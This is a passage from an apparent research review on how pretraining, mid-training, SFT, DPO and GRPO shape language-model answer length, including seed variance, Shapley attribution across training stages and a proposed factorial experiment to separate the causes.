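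Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *OctoThinker*, had more control over the starting point. Under the same GRPO recipe, Qwen2.5-3B's correct answers lengthened steadily, but Llama-3.2-3B's responses jumped to the limit of 4,096 tokens. Llama typically began with a boxed answer and then repeated itself until it reached the limit. The researchers gave Llama another 20 billion tokens of training before reinforcement learning, a stage known as mid-training, and varied the text it was trained on.

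After mid-training on FineMath-4plus, a collection of mathematical web pages, responses still reached the length limit. This was partly why the team switched to another collection, MegaMath-Web-Pro. They then replaced a tenth of the text with long worked reasoning. Scores after reinforcement learning improved, but response length jumped during training. When instruction data made up 1% of the text, length grew more smoothly if the worked solutions were short, but still jumped if they were long.

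These results show that the data used before post-training can determine how reinforcement learning changes response length. But both studies involve mathematics, and most of the extra text is reasoning or repetition, so they don't show that pretraining data make a chat assistant's ordinary replies longer.

### Differences between identical runs

A difference between two models means little unless it exceeds the difference between two runs of the same recipe. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model repeatedly, changing only the seed. Scores varied between runs by roughly twice the usually quoted error margin, which covers only the choice of test questions. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) tested a warm-up stage before ordinary pretraining and found that the same set-up sometimes helped in one run and hurt in another. Length can vary even more,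 as it did in the GRPO runs described earlier that differed only in data seed.

The pretraining seed may matter more than the fine-tuning seed. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo et al., 2026) compared which requests models refused. The correlation was 0.984 between models from the same pretraining run, 0.811 between models from different runs on the same data, and 0.779 between models from runs on different data. Repeating pretraining on the same data therefore changed which requests models refused almost as much as switching to different data did.

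In the cross-tuning experiment, Itzhak and colleagues varied the fine-tuning seed but had only one pretraining run of each of the two models. The biases they trace to pretraining could partly be accidents of those runs and might not reappear if the models were pretrained again on the same text.

Average length may be more predictable than these patterns. In the models that Chang and colleagues tested, the pretraining data explained 49% of the variation in refusal rates, the particular run explained 32%, and the fine-tuning seed explained 19%. An average over many prompts hides many differences on individual prompts. If length behaves the same way, two runs might produce similar average lengths but have their longest answers on different questions.

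### Why stage effects need not add up

Even without noise, the amount that one stage adds can depend on whether another stage came before it. The table below shows an invented example next to real measurements from *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025), which trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights on grade-school mathematics and used DPO for preference training.

| Training | Invented example (tokens) | Raghavendra and colleagues (characters) |
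|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 100 | 289 |
| SFT only | 200 | 426 |
| Preference training only | 110 | 568 |
| SFT, then preference training | 300 | 446 |

In the invented example, preference training lengthens answers by 10 tokens when applied to the base model, but by 100 when applied after SFT. Perhaps the base model rarely writes the kind of answer that the preference data reward, so there is little to strengthen until SFT has taught it. Someone who measured only the checkpoints of the finished model would see answer lengths of 100, 200 and 300 tokens, and might conclude that each stage adds 100 tokens on its own.

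The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors, averages what each stage adds over every order in which the stages could enter the comparison. Preference training adds 10 tokens if it enters first and 100 if it enters second, so its share is 55. SFT adds 100 if it enters first and 190 if it enters second, so its share is 145. Of the full increase of 200 tokens, 90 appear only when both stages are present, and the Shapley value splits those equally.

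That equal split is a convention for sharing credit, and it doesn't predict what would happen if a developer removed a stage. Dropping preference training from the finished pipeline would shorten answers by 100 tokens, not the 55 credited to it under the split.

In the real measurements, the average is misleading because it hides SFT's large effects. SFT lengthened the base model's answers by 138 characters but shortened the DPO model's by 122. These effects nearly cancel in the average, so SFT's Shapley value is only about 8 characters. DPO added 279 characters to the base model's answers but only about 20 after SFT, giving it a Shapley value of about 149.

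Models trained with DPO but without SFT often rambled when they tried to reason. One published answer repeats the same sentence about the price of boots five times. With SFT first, the model followed the format of its training examples and stopped at about their average length of 457 characters. SFT seems to have taught it where to end an answer, and DPO then had little effect on length.

Raghavendra and colleagues came closer than anyone else discussed here to crossing SFT with preference training and measuring length. But their comparison used only 50 questions and unequal amounts of training data, with 1,000 examples for SFT and 9,000 or 10,000 for DPO. They mainly wanted to learn how to divide a data budget, not what makes answers long.

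The order of training can also matter. The Shapley value ignores it, since SFT always comes before preference training in these comparisons. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained models on survey answers that mixed two groups' opinions and measured how far the models exaggerated the majority view. Of the five training sequences they tried, SFT followed by DPO and then GRPO exaggerated it least. Swapping DPO and GRPO made the exaggeration much stronger. They suggest that DPO makes a model so confident that its sampled answers mostly agree, which leaves GRPO few differences in reward to learn from. *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar result for reasoning, with two equally accurate checkpoints responding very differently to RLVR.

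### A factorial experiment on length

To separate the causes of answer length, researchers would need to vary five things independently: the architecture, the pretraining data, the length of the SFT examples, the preference labels, and whether the DPO loss is summed or averaged over tokens. No study described here has done this. The table lists possible settings and the result that would point to each cause.

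| Cause | Settings to compare | Result that would implicate it |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Components that give a stronger or weaker simplicity bias | Lengths differ although the data are the same at every stage |
| Pretraining data | Web text with or without answers written by assistants | A difference survives identical post-training |
| SFT length | Short or long versions of the same answers | Finished answers follow the version used |
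| Preference labels | The preferred answer is the longer one in 30%, 50% or 70% of pairs | Answers shorten at 30%, stay stable at 50% and grow at 70% |
| Loss | Sum or average over tokens | Answers grow under the sum even at 50% |

The preference data need the most care. Researchers could write short and long versions of each pair's good and bad answers, instead of filtering real pairs by length as Olmo 3's developers did. The good answer would always be labeled as preferred, and researchers would change only the share of pairs in which it is the longer one. The two losses also need separate values of β, because averaging over 200 tokens makes the difference in implicit reward about 200 times smaller.

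Testing causes in combination would be as informative as testing them singly. If the summed loss lengthens answers only when the labels favour long ones, it amplifies a preference in the data but doesn't create one. If simplicity bias helps a network learn the rule "longer is better", architectures with a stronger bias should lengthen their answers more when 70% of the labels favour the longer answer, shorten them more when 30% do, and match other architectures at 50%. If simplicity bias instead works against long text directly, those architectures should write shorter answers in all three conditions, and training should shorten their answers more easily than it lengthens them.

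Every model should get the same prompts, sampling temperature and generous token limit. Base models would also need the same example answers, at more than one length. The prompts should include easy questions with known minimal answers, so that the experiment measures verbosity as well as length. The results should include how many answers hit the token limit.

Scoring a fixed set of answers at every checkpoint would also help. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) describes this method for summaries. The researchers sampled summaries from a finished model, then measured how strongly the base, SFT, DPO and RLVR checkpoints each favoured the faithful ones over the unfaithful ones. For length, one could record the probability that each checkpoint gives to the end-of-sequence token after a short, complete answer. This would show when the model became less likely to stop there, even if its own answers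 had changed in other ways too.

The full design has 48 combinations. With three pretraining runs for each pairing of architecture and pretraining data, it would take 12 pretraining runs, 24 rounds of SFT and 144 of DPO. That is feasible for small models. Chang and colleagues post-trained 150 models with up to 1 billion weights, although they could start from public base models. *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), a study of Basque, reports on 17 models with 8 billion weights each, which cover most combinations of three starting models and three kinds of data. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes a controlled set-up that separates the effects of pretraining, mid-training and RL on reasoning.

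A much cheaper version would start every run from the same public base model, keeping architecture and pretraining data fixed. It would combine two lengths of SFT examples, three sets of preference labels and two losses, for 12 combinations, or 36 finished models with three seeds each. It couldn't test the role of simplicity bias, but it could separate the effects of the SFT examples, the preference labels and the loss.
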